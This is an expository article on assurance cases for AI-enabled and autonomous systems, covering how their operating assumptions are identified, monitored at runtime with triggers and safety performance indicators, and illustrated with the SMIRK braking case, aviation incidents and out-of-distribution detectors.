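# Monitoring the assumptions of an AI system's assurance case at runtime, and what to do when they fail

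## Assurance cases and the assumptions they rest on

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Developers of nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and AI systems write such cases to justify putting a system into use. Every case rests on assumptions, for example that a car drives only by daylight or that its camera lens is clean, and these can become false after testing ends. Runtime assumption monitoring means checking such assumptions while the system operates and acting when one fails.

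Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after the accidents of the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. As safety cases spread, regulators moved from prescribing methods to setting goals and leaving developers to show how they meet them. More recently, researchers have drafted safety cases for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, often without specifying where the models will be used. There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted them because they seemed likely to work, and that a case can become mere paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of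 a Royal Air Force Nimrod.

### Claims, argument and evidence

*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. The claims identify the harms to consider and the acceptable degree of risk. The evidence is the results of analyses, reviews and tests, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claims. Under the older approach to certification, a standard prescribes the processes and tests but leaves the claims and the argument largely implicit, so the argument's assumptions go largely unstated too. Rushby's example is a demanding coverage test for flight software. Developers must run it, but a reader cannot tell whether its purpose is to show thorough testing, good requirements or the absence of unintended functions.

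*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) is a small worked example. It presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead, and when one is less than four seconds from collision, a neural network examines the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that do not resemble the training data. The car brakes if the first network detects a pedestrian and the image passes both the anomaly detector and a rule-based sanity check.

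One requirement is that the detector miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The evidence is a test on 92,592 simulated images at that range, held out from training. The detector alone missed 0.18%, and adding the anomaly detector raised this to 3.2%, still within the limit. The team accepted the increase because the anomaly detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 0.21% of images, above the 0.1% limit, to 0.015%. The argument is that the miss rate will also stay below 7% on the road, because the test images are independent of the training images and cover the conditions in which the car will drive.

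That last step works only if the car drives in those conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. Borg and colleagues deliberately kept their system's domain small: a single-lane rural road with clear markings, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, clear daytime weather, no dirt on the sensors, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

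### What counts as an operating assumption

An operating assumption is a condition on the system, its surroundings, its users or its maintenance that the assurance case relies on and that could become false while the system is in use. It is easy to confuse with other parts of the case because the same words can appear in several of them.

| Part of the case | What it does | In the SMIRK case |
|---|---|---|
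| Requirement | States what the system must achieve | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m |
| Evidence | Records a result that developers already have | 0.18% missed in the verification images |
| Context | Fixes the scope of a claim | The claim concerns clear days on rural roads |
| Operating assumption | Names a condition that must stay true in use | It is a clear day now, on this road |

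A requirement states what the system must do, and a failure to meet it is a fault in the product. An assumption usually concerns something that the component in question does not control. Evidence records past results, so a change in the weather does not alter the detector's test score, although it may make the score irrelevant. Context and assumption are the hardest to separate. "Clear daytime weather", given as context, defines the scope of the claim, and a scope of that kind cannot be false. But a car can drive out of that scope, so the case depends on the unstated assumption that the car will stay inside it.

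The standard notations help only partly. Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, whose authoritative definition is ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). Its diagrams link goals (the claims) through strategies to solutions, which point to evidence. Assumptions have their own symbol, and Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for a diagramming tool, describes an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The rival notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence, treats assumptions similarly. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) defines an assumption as a claim asserted as true without justification.

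Both definitions classify a statement as an assumption because it lacks support, whereas a statement is an operating assumption because what it describes can change, so the two sets only partly overlap. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, the method that Borg and colleagues followed, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) label as an assumption the statement that engineers have correctly defined the safety requirements for the learned component. That statement may be wrong, but a change in weather or light does not make it wrong. The same diagram labels the description of the operating environment as context, although it includes conditions that do change with the weather and light. Anyone who collects only the boxes labelled "assumption" will therefore miss much of what needs monitoring.

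### What a false assumption takes away

Rushby proposed writing the elements of a case as theorems of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

where A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions, S is the system or its design, R is the requirement, and the symbol ⊢ means "proves". For the pedestrian detector, A₁ might be daylight, A₂ a clean lens and A₃ a road with at most one person on it. S is the detector with its radar and brakes, and R is the 7% limit.

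Suppose that dusk falls and A₁ becomes false. This is a violation, meaning a state in which an operating assumption is false, whether or not harm follows and whether or not any monitor registers it. The theorem is still valid, because it states only what follows if all the assumptions hold, but it can no longer be used to conclude R. R may still be true, because the detector may happen to work at dusk, or because the road is empty and nothing depends on the detector. Rushby likewise notes that a violated assumption does not necessarily mean that failure is imminent, because the current situation may not require it. In that case a sharper analysis could have proved R from weaker assumptions. The operator now has no argument that the system is safe, which is a reason for caution but not proof of danger. Rushby therefore allows a range of responses, from logging the violation to starting a repair.

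Instead of the formal style, some advocates of assurance cases follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who held that practical arguments need qualifiers such as "presumably" in place of proof. Rushby replies that doubts about a machine concern facts, unlike doubts in ethics or aesthetics, so engineers can record each doubt as an assumption instead of qualifying the conclusion. They can then analyze what supports the assumption, what could make it false and what would happen if it were, and sometimes they can check it during operation.

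This is a persuasive way to organize an assurance case, but it does not literally describe a case like SMIRK's, because a miss rate on test images is a statistical estimate, not a result derived from a design. Even where a true proof exists, it supports only part of the case. SRI's *assurance cases*, a web page on this line of work, points out that formal verification establishes only that one formal model is consistent with another. Other parts of the case must show that the models match the real system and that the assumptions hold.

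The list can also be incomplete. In Borg and colleagues' verification data, the detector alone missed 165 of the 1,031 images of partly hidden pedestrians, or 16%. The overall miss rate stayed low because such images were rare. If half the images in operation showed partly hidden pedestrians, the detector would miss about 8% overall and break the requirement, even though every listed condition of the operational design domain still held. The 7% claim therefore rests on a further assumption about how often pedestrians are partly hidden.

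### Where assumptions come from

Sorting assumptions by subject makes gaps of this kind easier to find, and it also shows who could notice a violation.

Assumptions about the environment are the most familiar, and the operational design domain records most of them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an object classifier intended only for good lighting. The restriction may come from the sensors, past use, or the data used to train and test the model. If the system later operates in low light, its classifications may no longer meet the safety requirements.

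Assurance cases also rest on assumptions about sensors and hardware. SMIRK needs a clean camera and a computer fast enough to process ten images a second. Rushby describes a more dangerous example, in which a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, went through a series of wild excursions on 1 August 2005. The unit that supplies the autopilot with air and motion data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the restart algorithm assumed that at most one would be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs. Rushby adds that monitoring this assumption directly would not have been feasible, because systems cannot always detect which of their components are faulty.

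The central assumption about the learned component is that its inputs in operation resemble those developers used to train and test it. SMIRK's requirements cover only pedestrians in upright poses, so the assurance case does not cover a person sitting or lying on the road.

A hazard analysis often contains unstated assumptions about users. For an automatic braking system, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake, and unnecessary braking as barely controllable because the driver can do nothing to counteract it. The first rating holds only if the driver is watching the road. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to account for automation bias, the tendency of people to trust an automated system too readily, whenever the assurance case relies on a human as overseer or fallback. If a braking system works well, drivers may pay less attention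 to the road, even though its safety case relies on that attention.

A list of assumptions drawn up at design time most easily leaves out maintenance. The SRI page includes the condition that the versions in use are the ones engineers verified, which any software update can break. Rules that permit operation with known faults also depend on those faults leaving the essential functions intact. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Both of its fuel control computers had known faults but met the minimum for flight. The one ranked as healthier gave correct pumping commands but could not transmit them, and the backup did not start because the computers did not report that both had failed. Rushby blames faulty requirements for the incident. The aircraft also complied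 with its maintenance rules without being in the condition on which those rules depended.

### Why learned components make the problem sharper

All these kinds of assumption except the one about training data also apply to conventional software. Rushby thought violated assumptions would be the main source of failure in well-certified software, because the development process is so effective at making code match its requirements. An engineer can look up what such a program should do with a strange input in the specification, or at least see that the specification doesn't cover it.

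A trained network has no such text. Bloomfield and colleagues call perception algorithms "notoriously difficult to specify", and note that methods for proving a classifier stable around particular inputs are limited because nobody can list all future inputs. Developers find out what the network does outside the tested conditions by trying it there.

SMIRK's developers trained its pedestrian detector on three human figures and added a few images of cylinders as examples of non-pedestrians. In a later test without the anomaly detector, the pedestrian detector mistook cones and spheres for people, cones about twice as often as spheres. A reader could not have predicted this from a specification. The anomaly detector rejected all of these shapes, but it also rejected some people. It caused 2,762 additional misses in the verification data, and 2,546 of them involved a single figure, a male construction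 worker. SMIRK's operational design domain includes road workers, but the training images had none, a gap that would put road workers at risk in a real car.

Habli and colleagues observe that a running system usually has no ground truth against which to compare an image classifier's output, because a car that already had certain information about where pedestrians were would not need the classifier. A monitor can therefore seldom check directly that the classifier is right, but it can more often check whether the conditions under which the classifier achieved its test score still hold. This is why assumptions matter so much for learned components.

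### From a proposal to a research programme

Engineers monitored running systems long before anyone tied the practice to assurance cases; the idea of a reference monitor for computer security dates from 1972. In a 2008 paper, Rushby argued that engineers should take the properties to monitor from the assurance case, which states the assumptions and the system-level safety claims. He called this the "main novelty" of the approach. Checking a unit of critical software against its own detailed requirements yields little, he argued, because the unit nearly always meets them even when the wider system is in trouble.

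Nine years later the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built a research programme around a similar idea. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the briefing for prospective bidders, cites an estimate that proving a self-driving car safe by test driving alone would take 11 billion miles and 500 years. Model-based verification could reduce this burden for conventional systems in well-understood surroundings, but not for systems that learn from data and operate in unstructured surroundings. The programme therefore paired "conditional evidence" from design time with monitors and guards that work during operation, so that a proof or test result would count only while its conditions held.

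Neema divided the work into four areas: design for assurance, monitoring and control, assurance cases that software re-evaluates during operation, and platforms for experiments. The design teams could give the monitoring teams assumptions to validate, much as Rushby had suggested. The plan ran from 2018 to 2022, with an autonomous ship as an illustrative platform. Its sample targets, which were goals for bidders and not results, were to cut monitoring overhead from 50% to 10% of the system's normal resource use and to raise the number of pieces of conditional evidence in a case from 10 to 1,000. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a project summary from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), calls the resulting concept continual assurance. Developers provide assurance provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate it as the system and its environment change.

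Hawkins and colleagues' 2021 guidance requires a machine-learning safety case to include monitoring of key assumptions and some means of reducing the risk when one fails. Its example is a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector depends on daylight. The assumption is that there is enough light, and the monitor is whatever measures the light level. The trigger, the rule that turns a measurement into a decision to act, is a limit in the description of the operating environment. The fallback, the action that follows, is to hand control back to a human driver. The example leaves out the operating procedure that a working system also needs, a written rule that sets how many seconds the driver has to take over and what must happen if the driver does not.

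## Choosing which assumptions to monitor

Operating assumptions can go unnoticed in any part of an assurance case, so the search for what to monitor has to cover the whole argument. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) object that developers tend to monitor whatever data are available, or rely on engineering judgement alone, and so cannot explain why their monitors are enough. In their method, engineers take each claim, piece of evidence, statement of context and assumption in the safety case and ask what could happen in operation to defeat it.

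### From a claim to a trigger

The worked example is the object detector of a self-driving car. The safety case claims that the detector meets a certain safety requirement. It supports the claim with test results and with an argument that the developers designed and built the detector soundly. For the top claim, the steps are:

1. Take the element: the detector meets its safety requirement.
2. Write a challenge claim, a statement that would undermine the element if it were true: the performance observed in operation does not meet the requirement.
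3. Name the counter-evidence, the observation that would support the challenge: measurements of the detector's performance on the road.
4. Decide what to monitor: missed pedestrians across the whole fleet.
5. Choose a criterion for judging what the monitor finds: misses per 1,000 miles.
6. Set the trigger: a rate more than 10% above the rate in the test results.

Before the car enters service, when every challenge is still hypothetical, the engineers write down which observations would defeat the element. The operator then watches for those observations.

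Lower-level claims yield different monitors. Test results apply to the real car only if the test platform resembles it. A new sensor or processor may mean that it no longer does, so someone has to report such changes. The argument that the software was developed soundly covers only the software that the team developed, so something has to check which version is running. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive nine monitors from these and related parts of the case.

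| Counter-evidence | What to monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection performance in service | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in tests |
| Observations of the operating context | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours | Images outside the test distribution |
| Vehicle change reports | Physical changes, such as new sensors | Possible effect on software performance | Notice of a modification |
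| Software bug reports | Errors discovered in operation | Errors in object detection | Notice of such an error |
| Incident reports | Reports from vehicle operators | Incidents related to object detection | Notice of a possibly hazardous incident |
| Camera maintenance records | Camera calibration | Time since last calibration | More than 6 months |
| Camera drift measurements | Drift in camera images | Rate of drift | Faster than the design assumes |
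| Software update | Version of the detection software | Any change to it | An unapproved version is running |
| Status of the lidar (a laser rangefinder) | Lidar health | Availability | No output reaches the detector |

Several of these monitors are procedures that people carry out, such as filing a change report. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy still count them as monitors because an operator who isn't told about a new processor is as badly informed as one whose light sensor has failed.

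The 10% margin marks the point where the test results no longer describe performance on the road, which should come before the car becomes unacceptably dangerous. In the example, the detector comfortably beat its requirement in testing, so a fleet that performs 10% worse still meets it. For the simulated braking system SMIRK, which had a tested miss rate of 3.2% and a limit of 7%, a trigger with this margin would fire at about 3.5%.

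Missed pedestrians are the most informative thing to count but also the hardest, because a car usually has no record of a pedestrian it failed to detect. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy leave open how the operator would find the misses. A second type of sensor might reveal some, and people reviewing recordings might find others. An incomplete count makes the trigger less sensitive. If reviewers found only half the misses, the trigger wouldn't fire until the true rate reached 2.2 times the tested rate.

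The miss rate also varies by chance. Suppose the rate predicted from the tests is two misses per 1,000 miles and misses occur independently. Even if nothing has changed, about a third of all 1,000-mile stretches will contain three or more misses, well over the 10% margin. Distinguishing a real 10% rise from chance takes about 400 expected misses, or 200,000 miles of driving. Only a fleet can cover that distance quickly, so this monitor has to pool data from many vehicles.

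The method makes the choice of monitors traceable, since each row of the table refers to an element of the case. Engineers still have to use judgement to imagine what could defeat each element, and they can list only the events they foresee. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrated the method on a simplified case and left trials by independent engineers for later. There is no evidence yet that monitors chosen this way catch more problems than those experienced engineers would choose without it.

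### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires something similar, which it calls safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, a blog post by Koopman and Kane (2021), defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false.

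A safety indicator needs all three parts. A smooth ride through corners is not a safety indicator if no claim in the safety case depends on it, even though it is measurable and desirable. A 1% rate of missed objects on one camera becomes an indicator only once someone works out how low the rate must be for this car, with its other sensors, in the place where it drives. The count of missed pedestrians in the table qualifies because it has a rate, a 10% margin and a claim that the rate can refute.

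An indicator differs from a device that stops the car. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows a certain type of incident once per 100 million km. When one car has such an incident, that incident may be the one the case allows. Only the whole fleet's history can show whether such incidents are too frequent, and by then the individual car can do nothing useful about it.

An indicator can refute a claim but cannot prove it. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out that a claim may be false while its indicator still looks healthy, because no indicator catches every way the claim can fail. They add that a real safety case is too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim, so engineers have to choose which claims to monitor.

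UL 4600 offers some help with that choice by distinguishing lagging from leading indicators. Lagging indicators count system-level events that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators give warning before a serious loss, for example when a fail-safe activates unexpectedly or one sensor misses pedestrians that the others detect. The standard does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the risk predicted from leading indicators with the losses that followed, and correcting the predictions. An assumption is therefore a better candidate for monitoring if its failure produces a visible sign before anyone gets hurt.

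### Connecting the argument to running code

A table on paper does not show an operator which part of the argument to reconsider when a trigger fires. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording this connection in the assurance case itself. An engineer annotates a goal in the argument diagram with the condition to check and an identifier for the monitor that checks it. The same identifier appears in the monitor's logs. When the monitor detects a violation, software marks the goal "Reopened" and attaches the log entry, so that a reader of the case can see which claim has lost its support. Other annotations set a minimum confidence for a goal, which requires probabilistic monitors.

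Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. It slows down when the dose rate passes one threshold and halts at a higher one. So far the team has built only the design-time part. A software plugin reruns a probabilistic analysis of the robot whenever an engineer changes the properties to verify, then regenerates the matching part of the argument. Engineers insert the monitoring annotations by hand, and the team plans to build the monitors later.

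*Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues at NASA, describes Troupe, a project to develop a group of rovers that map their surroundings together. A rover that misjudges its own position may get stuck or hit an obstacle. Its position sensor is noisy, so an algorithm called a Kalman filter combines successive readings into a steadier estimate. Very large errors can distort this estimate, so the safety analysis relied on two checks to remove them before filtering. The team initially estimated that these checks would catch 99% of such errors.

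To turn such requirements into monitors, the team wrote them in FRET, a NASA tool that accepts a restricted form of English with exact meanings. One requirement is that whenever the quality of the position signal becomes critical, it must recover to the "low" level within one second. FRET translates this into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events:

□ (critical → ◇≤1s low)

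The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "at some moment within the next second". Two other tools turn such formulas into running monitors. Ogma generates a monitoring application around code from Copilot, a language for writing monitors. The Copilot compiler produces C code that runs in predictable time with a fixed amount of memory, and a proof that the code matches the specification. R2U2 is a separate program that reads the rover's internal messages once a second and evaluates the formulas, so the control software doesn't need to change.

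In a test, the team left one rover on a table for a minute and then moved it by hand. As expected, the Copilot monitor counted invalid positions when the position and speed estimates became unreasonable. The rover broke the signal-quality requirement only during startup. The test shows that a written requirement can be turned into a working monitor, but it does not check the 99% estimate. The proof of the Copilot code also does not show that the engineers chose the right requirement. Operators can see the results on a ground control screen, but NASA, too, has left feeding them back into the assurance case to future work.

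### What a monitor can observe

These tools can check a condition only if it affects the signals available to them. The simplest case is a direct check, in which the monitor reads what the assumption is about. For example, a program can compare its own version number with a list of approved versions, and a monitor can detect that a lidar signal is missing.

More often, the monitor has to infer the condition from something else. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. The car can use the rain sensor of its automatic windscreen wipers instead of a purpose-built instrument, and treat the switch to rapid wiping as the limit. This is acceptable because rapid wiping starts in lighter rain than the real limit, so errors tend to be on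 the safe side. The guidance also suggests that a drone able to fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might work to a limit of 12 km/h, to allow for late or inaccurate readings.

Inferring whether an assumption holds from indirect evidence can also miss a failure. The six-month limit on camera calibration in the table has this weakness, since a camera can go out of alignment the day after a technician calibrates it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy pair the limit with a measurement of the drift itself, which is a more direct check on alignment.

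Neither approach works for some assumptions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera works only if it can detect body heat through the workers' clothing. It cannot check this assumption, because it cannot distinguish a worker whose clothing hides the heat from an empty space. Adler and Klaes suggest restricting what workers may wear, which replaces an unobservable condition with one that a supervisor can see.

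The Boeing 777 upset near Perth in 2005 lies between these cases. The restart algorithm in the aircraft's air data unit assumed that at most one accelerometer was faulty, and Rushby argues that no monitor could have checked this directly. However, Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, quote the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) finding that the unit processed inputs from a "known faulty accelerometer". The system therefore had information about at least one failure and used the failed part anyway.

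A check of the recorded faults might have kept that accelerometer out of use. But it could not have shown that the assumption held, because a single recorded fault could mean one real fault or two. The ATSB's official report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007), also describes signs elsewhere in the aircraft: a low-airspeed advisory, a slip indicator deflected fully to the right, and then contradictory speed indications. A monitor that compared these signals could have detected that something was wrong with the air data, without identifying the faulty part.

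When engineers do not know which signal would reveal a violated assumption, they can use anomaly detection, which looks for any departure from usual behaviour. Rushby traces the idea to computer security, where a program that starts behaving differently may have a virus. Rushby proposes building the model of normal behaviour from how the program behaves during testing. Engineers test critical software very thoroughly and fix the faults they find, so the recorded behaviour should be sound. Security tools often derive the model from the program's code instead, but here the code already contains the mistaken assumption, so the model would treat its effects as normal.

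An anomaly alarm is weaker evidence than a failed direct check, because the cause may be a situation that the tests did not include rather than a fault. When an untested situation is the more likely explanation, Rushby recommends that the system log the event and not attempt a repair. A repair can do harm when there is no fault, as it did on 12 May 1997, when the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were recovering from a major upset. The aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees a second. The display system had a fixed rule that such a rate was implausible, so it reset itself and the screens went blank. The roll was real, and the pilots lost instruments they needed for the recovery.

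### Giving "eventually" a deadline

Even with the right signals, a monitor can check only requirements that have a suitable form. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which rule out some bad event ("the tank never runs dry"), from liveness properties, which require some good event to happen eventually ("the pumps eventually move fuel into the tank").

The difference matters because a monitor has only a record of the past. If a safety property fails, it fails at a definite moment, and the record up to that moment proves it. No finite record can prove that a liveness property such as "the pumps eventually activate" is false, because the pumps might still start later, however long they have been idle. Rushby solves this by adding a deadline. "The fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour" is a safety property, because an hour without pumping is a definite bad event. In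 the notation above, ◇ pump becomes □ ◇≤1h pump.

Rushby devised this example for the Airbus A340 fuel emergency of February 2005. According to FlightGlobal, automatic feed from the centre tank stopped three hours into the flight, with 5,300 kg left. *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2007), from the CAA, the British regulator, puts the first loss of engine power some 11 hours after take-off. A one-hour deadline would have expired about seven hours earlier. Rushby writes that two engines flamed out, but in the CAA's account the second only began to lose power and recovered when the crew opened valves to share fuel between the engines. The aircraft landed on three engines.

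The one-hour deadline is only an example. The pumps may properly stay idle for longer when the tanks that feed the engines are full, so a deadline set without regard to tank level would cause false alarms. Rushby also suggests monitoring whether those tanks stay above a minimum level, which is more directly related to the danger of the engines running out of fuel.

Where the monitor takes its measurements also matters. The controlling fuel computer's correct commands never reached the pumps, so a monitor would have detected the problem from the fuel levels but not from the commands.

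The aircraft had an alternate low-fuel warning, but it failed to reach the crew. The official causes, as Aviation Safety Network reproduces them, include the logic of the flight warning computer, which disregarded the data behind the alternate warning because it determined that at least one fuel computer was still working. The warning therefore depended on the health of the equipment whose failure it should have exposed.

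### Established, violated or unknown

That design left no room for the possibility that the fuel computers' condition was simply unclear. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proposes that a monitor should return one of three verdicts on an assumption:

- **Established** means that adequate evidence shows that the assumption holds.
- **Violated** means that the evidence shows that it is false.
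- **Unknown** covers everything else, including evidence that is missing, out of date, ambiguous or from a source that the monitor cannot authenticate.

A monitor with only two verdicts has to count unclear cases as good or bad, and designers easily let the absence of an alarm count as good. For example, if a car's maintenance record is missing, a rule that fires when the last calibration is more than six months old will not fire, because there is no date to compare. A monitor with a third verdict, "unknown", returns that instead, and the operator has to decide what to do. Gopinath makes the general point that a lack of detected violations proves nothing unless someone has shown that the monitor would have detected them.

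An assumption can also be ambiguous itself. Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature falls, rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot's specification doesn't define the point at which conditions are no longer permitted. A better sensor would not resolve this, so the engineers have to define the boundary more precisely or accept that the monitor will return "unknown" in sleet.

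Even a correct "established" has a short life. As Gopinath notes, evidence that an assumption held when the monitor checked it does not show that it will hold throughout the next action. To cover the action, engineers need a limit on how fast the condition can change. Suppose that a detector needs light of at least x_min, the light meter reads x with an error of at most e, the light can fall by at most r per second, and the action takes t seconds. The assumption will hold throughout if

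x − e − r·t ≥ x_min

Suppose, using invented figures, that the detector needs 1,000 lux (a unit of illumination) and the meter can be wrong by up to 50 lux. At dusk the light falls by at most 2 lux per second, and the manoeuvre takes 10 seconds. The reading must then be at least 1,070 lux when the manoeuvre starts. Without this margin, a reading of 1,001 lux could pass the check even though the light might fall below 1,000 lux before the manoeuvre ends.

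The calculation works for dusk because the light fades slowly. At the entrance to a tunnel, the light can drop by thousands of lux in a second, and no practical margin covers that. The car needs a different source of evidence there, such as a map that shows the tunnel ahead. In software, the designer can sometimes avoid the problem by joining the check and the action into one indivisible step, so nothing can change between them. For instance, a loader can verify a program and run the same copy it verified, instead of rereading the file.

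The interval between checks also limits what a monitor can establish about the past. On the Troupe rovers, R2U2 ran once a second while checking a requirement with a one-second deadline. A signal that stays critical for 1.5 seconds breaks the requirement, but the monitor may record only one critical reading, and a harmless half-second dip can produce the same reading. To distinguish the two, a monitor has to sample several times within the deadline.

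### Violations that do no harm, and dangers missing from the list

When a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight drives at dusk on an empty road, it violates the daylight assumption without causing harm. The sharper analysis Rushby has in mind for such cases might replace this assumption with the weaker one that it is daylight or nobody is ahead. The weaker assumption holds more often, so monitoring it would raise fewer needless alarms.

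The refined assumption is logically better but harder to monitor, because the car would have to check whether anybody is ahead at dusk using the same detector whose performance at dusk is in doubt. Refinement helps when the system can check the additional condition independently. For example, an overdue camera calibration does not matter while the car is parked, and the wheel sensors can confirm that it is not moving. A sensible rule is to choose the weakest assumption that the system can check independently.

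The alarm on the empty road was correct, because daylight had ended and the assumption no longer held. Whether the car should respond is a separate decision. If engineers record every harmless violation as a monitor error, they will be tempted to relax the trigger until the monitor also fails to raise an alarm at dusk on a busy road.

The opposite case, in which every listed assumption holds but the system is still dangerous, is more serious. On a road with many partly hidden pedestrians, SMIRK's detector could exceed its 7% limit without triggering the monitors for light and dirt. A monitor attached to the claim itself, the overall miss rate, could still reveal the problem. Adler and Klaes recommend attaching indicators to claims as well as assumptions because a failed claim can expose a situation that nobody thought to list.

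Ratiu and colleagues extend the idea with indicators that check the other indicators. One fires when a loss occurs without warning from any indicator on the lower-level claims. Another fires when an indicator on a higher-level claim fails while all those below it pass, which can happen before any loss. If the fleet's miss rate rose while the checks on light, calibration and software version all passed, engineers would learn that a condition they had not listed mattered. They could then examine the missed pedestrians for a common feature, such as being partly hidden behind parked cars, and add a monitor for it.

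Such checks can reveal gaps in the list but cannot show that it is complete, so its completeness remains a premise of the assurance case. Ratiu and colleagues themselves raise the objection that perhaps no set of indicators is sufficient in an open and changing environment. They have yet to validate their additional indicators in practice. The indicators also depend on someone noticing the misses, and a pedestrian whom the car failed to detect and narrowly avoided may not appear in anyone's data.

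## Measuring confidence that an assumption holds

For many assumptions about learned components, a monitor that chooses between "established", "violated" and "unknown" would nearly always have to return "unknown". For example, no instrument measures whether the scene ahead resembles the images used to train a pedestrian detector. The computer's ordinary health checks do not help either, because a model's performance can decline as its data change while processor and memory use stay normal (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*). The system does have partial evidence, such as an unusual image or a loss of contrast. That evidence might make the assumption 95% likely or 20% likely, and an operator would want to treat those cases differently.

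According to *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025), this difficulty arises because sensor readings do not uniquely identify a system's state, and because both the system and its sensors may behave partly at random. A sonar reading of 12 metres could come from a vehicle 12 metres from a pipeline, or from one at 10 metres with a noisy sensor. A series of readings makes some states more likely than others, so a monitor can estimate the probability of each state even when it cannot determine which one the system is in.

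Engineers can also use probabilities instead of adding deadlines to "eventually" requirements. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) considers a system that moves among a finite number of states with fixed but unknown probabilities. The monitor finds the probabilities that best explain the record so far. It can then return "true" or "false" for the requirement at any moment, with a confidence level. The method adds the assumption that the probabilities stay fixed, which wear or a change of weather could make false.

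### What an out-of-distribution score measures

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data used to train or test a learned component. A detector of such inputs scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. Many detectors take the score from the component itself.

One method uses the network's features, the numbers in its last internal layer before it chooses an answer. Engineers record the average features μ_c of the training images in each class c, and the spread Σ of the features around those averages. For a new image with features z, the score is

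s = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The score is the negative of the squared distance from an input's features to the nearest class average. Dividing the distance by the spread of the training features makes a deviation count for less in directions where those features vary widely. A low score means that the input's features are far from anything in training.

Another method uses the highest probability that the network assigns to any of its possible answers as the score. A classifier that gives 0.99 to "car" and 0.01 to "truck" scores 0.99, and one that gives 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.55. A third method trains a separate network to compress images and rebuild them. This network rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) used this method to detect excessively bright scenes in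 a driving simulator.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first two methods have a flaw that no adjustment can fix. Training a network to distinguish cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from either. If some feature of the dog matches a truck, the network may confidently answer "truck". The feature score measures whether the network's internal response is unusual, and the probability score measures whether the network is uncertain among the classes it was trained on. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A blurred image of a familiar object, for example, can also leave the network uncertain.

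Their experiments support this. They trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The usual measure of such a detector is the area under the curve, which is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen familiar image and a randomly chosen unfamiliar one in the right order. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The feature score reached 0.537, because training had never required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats.

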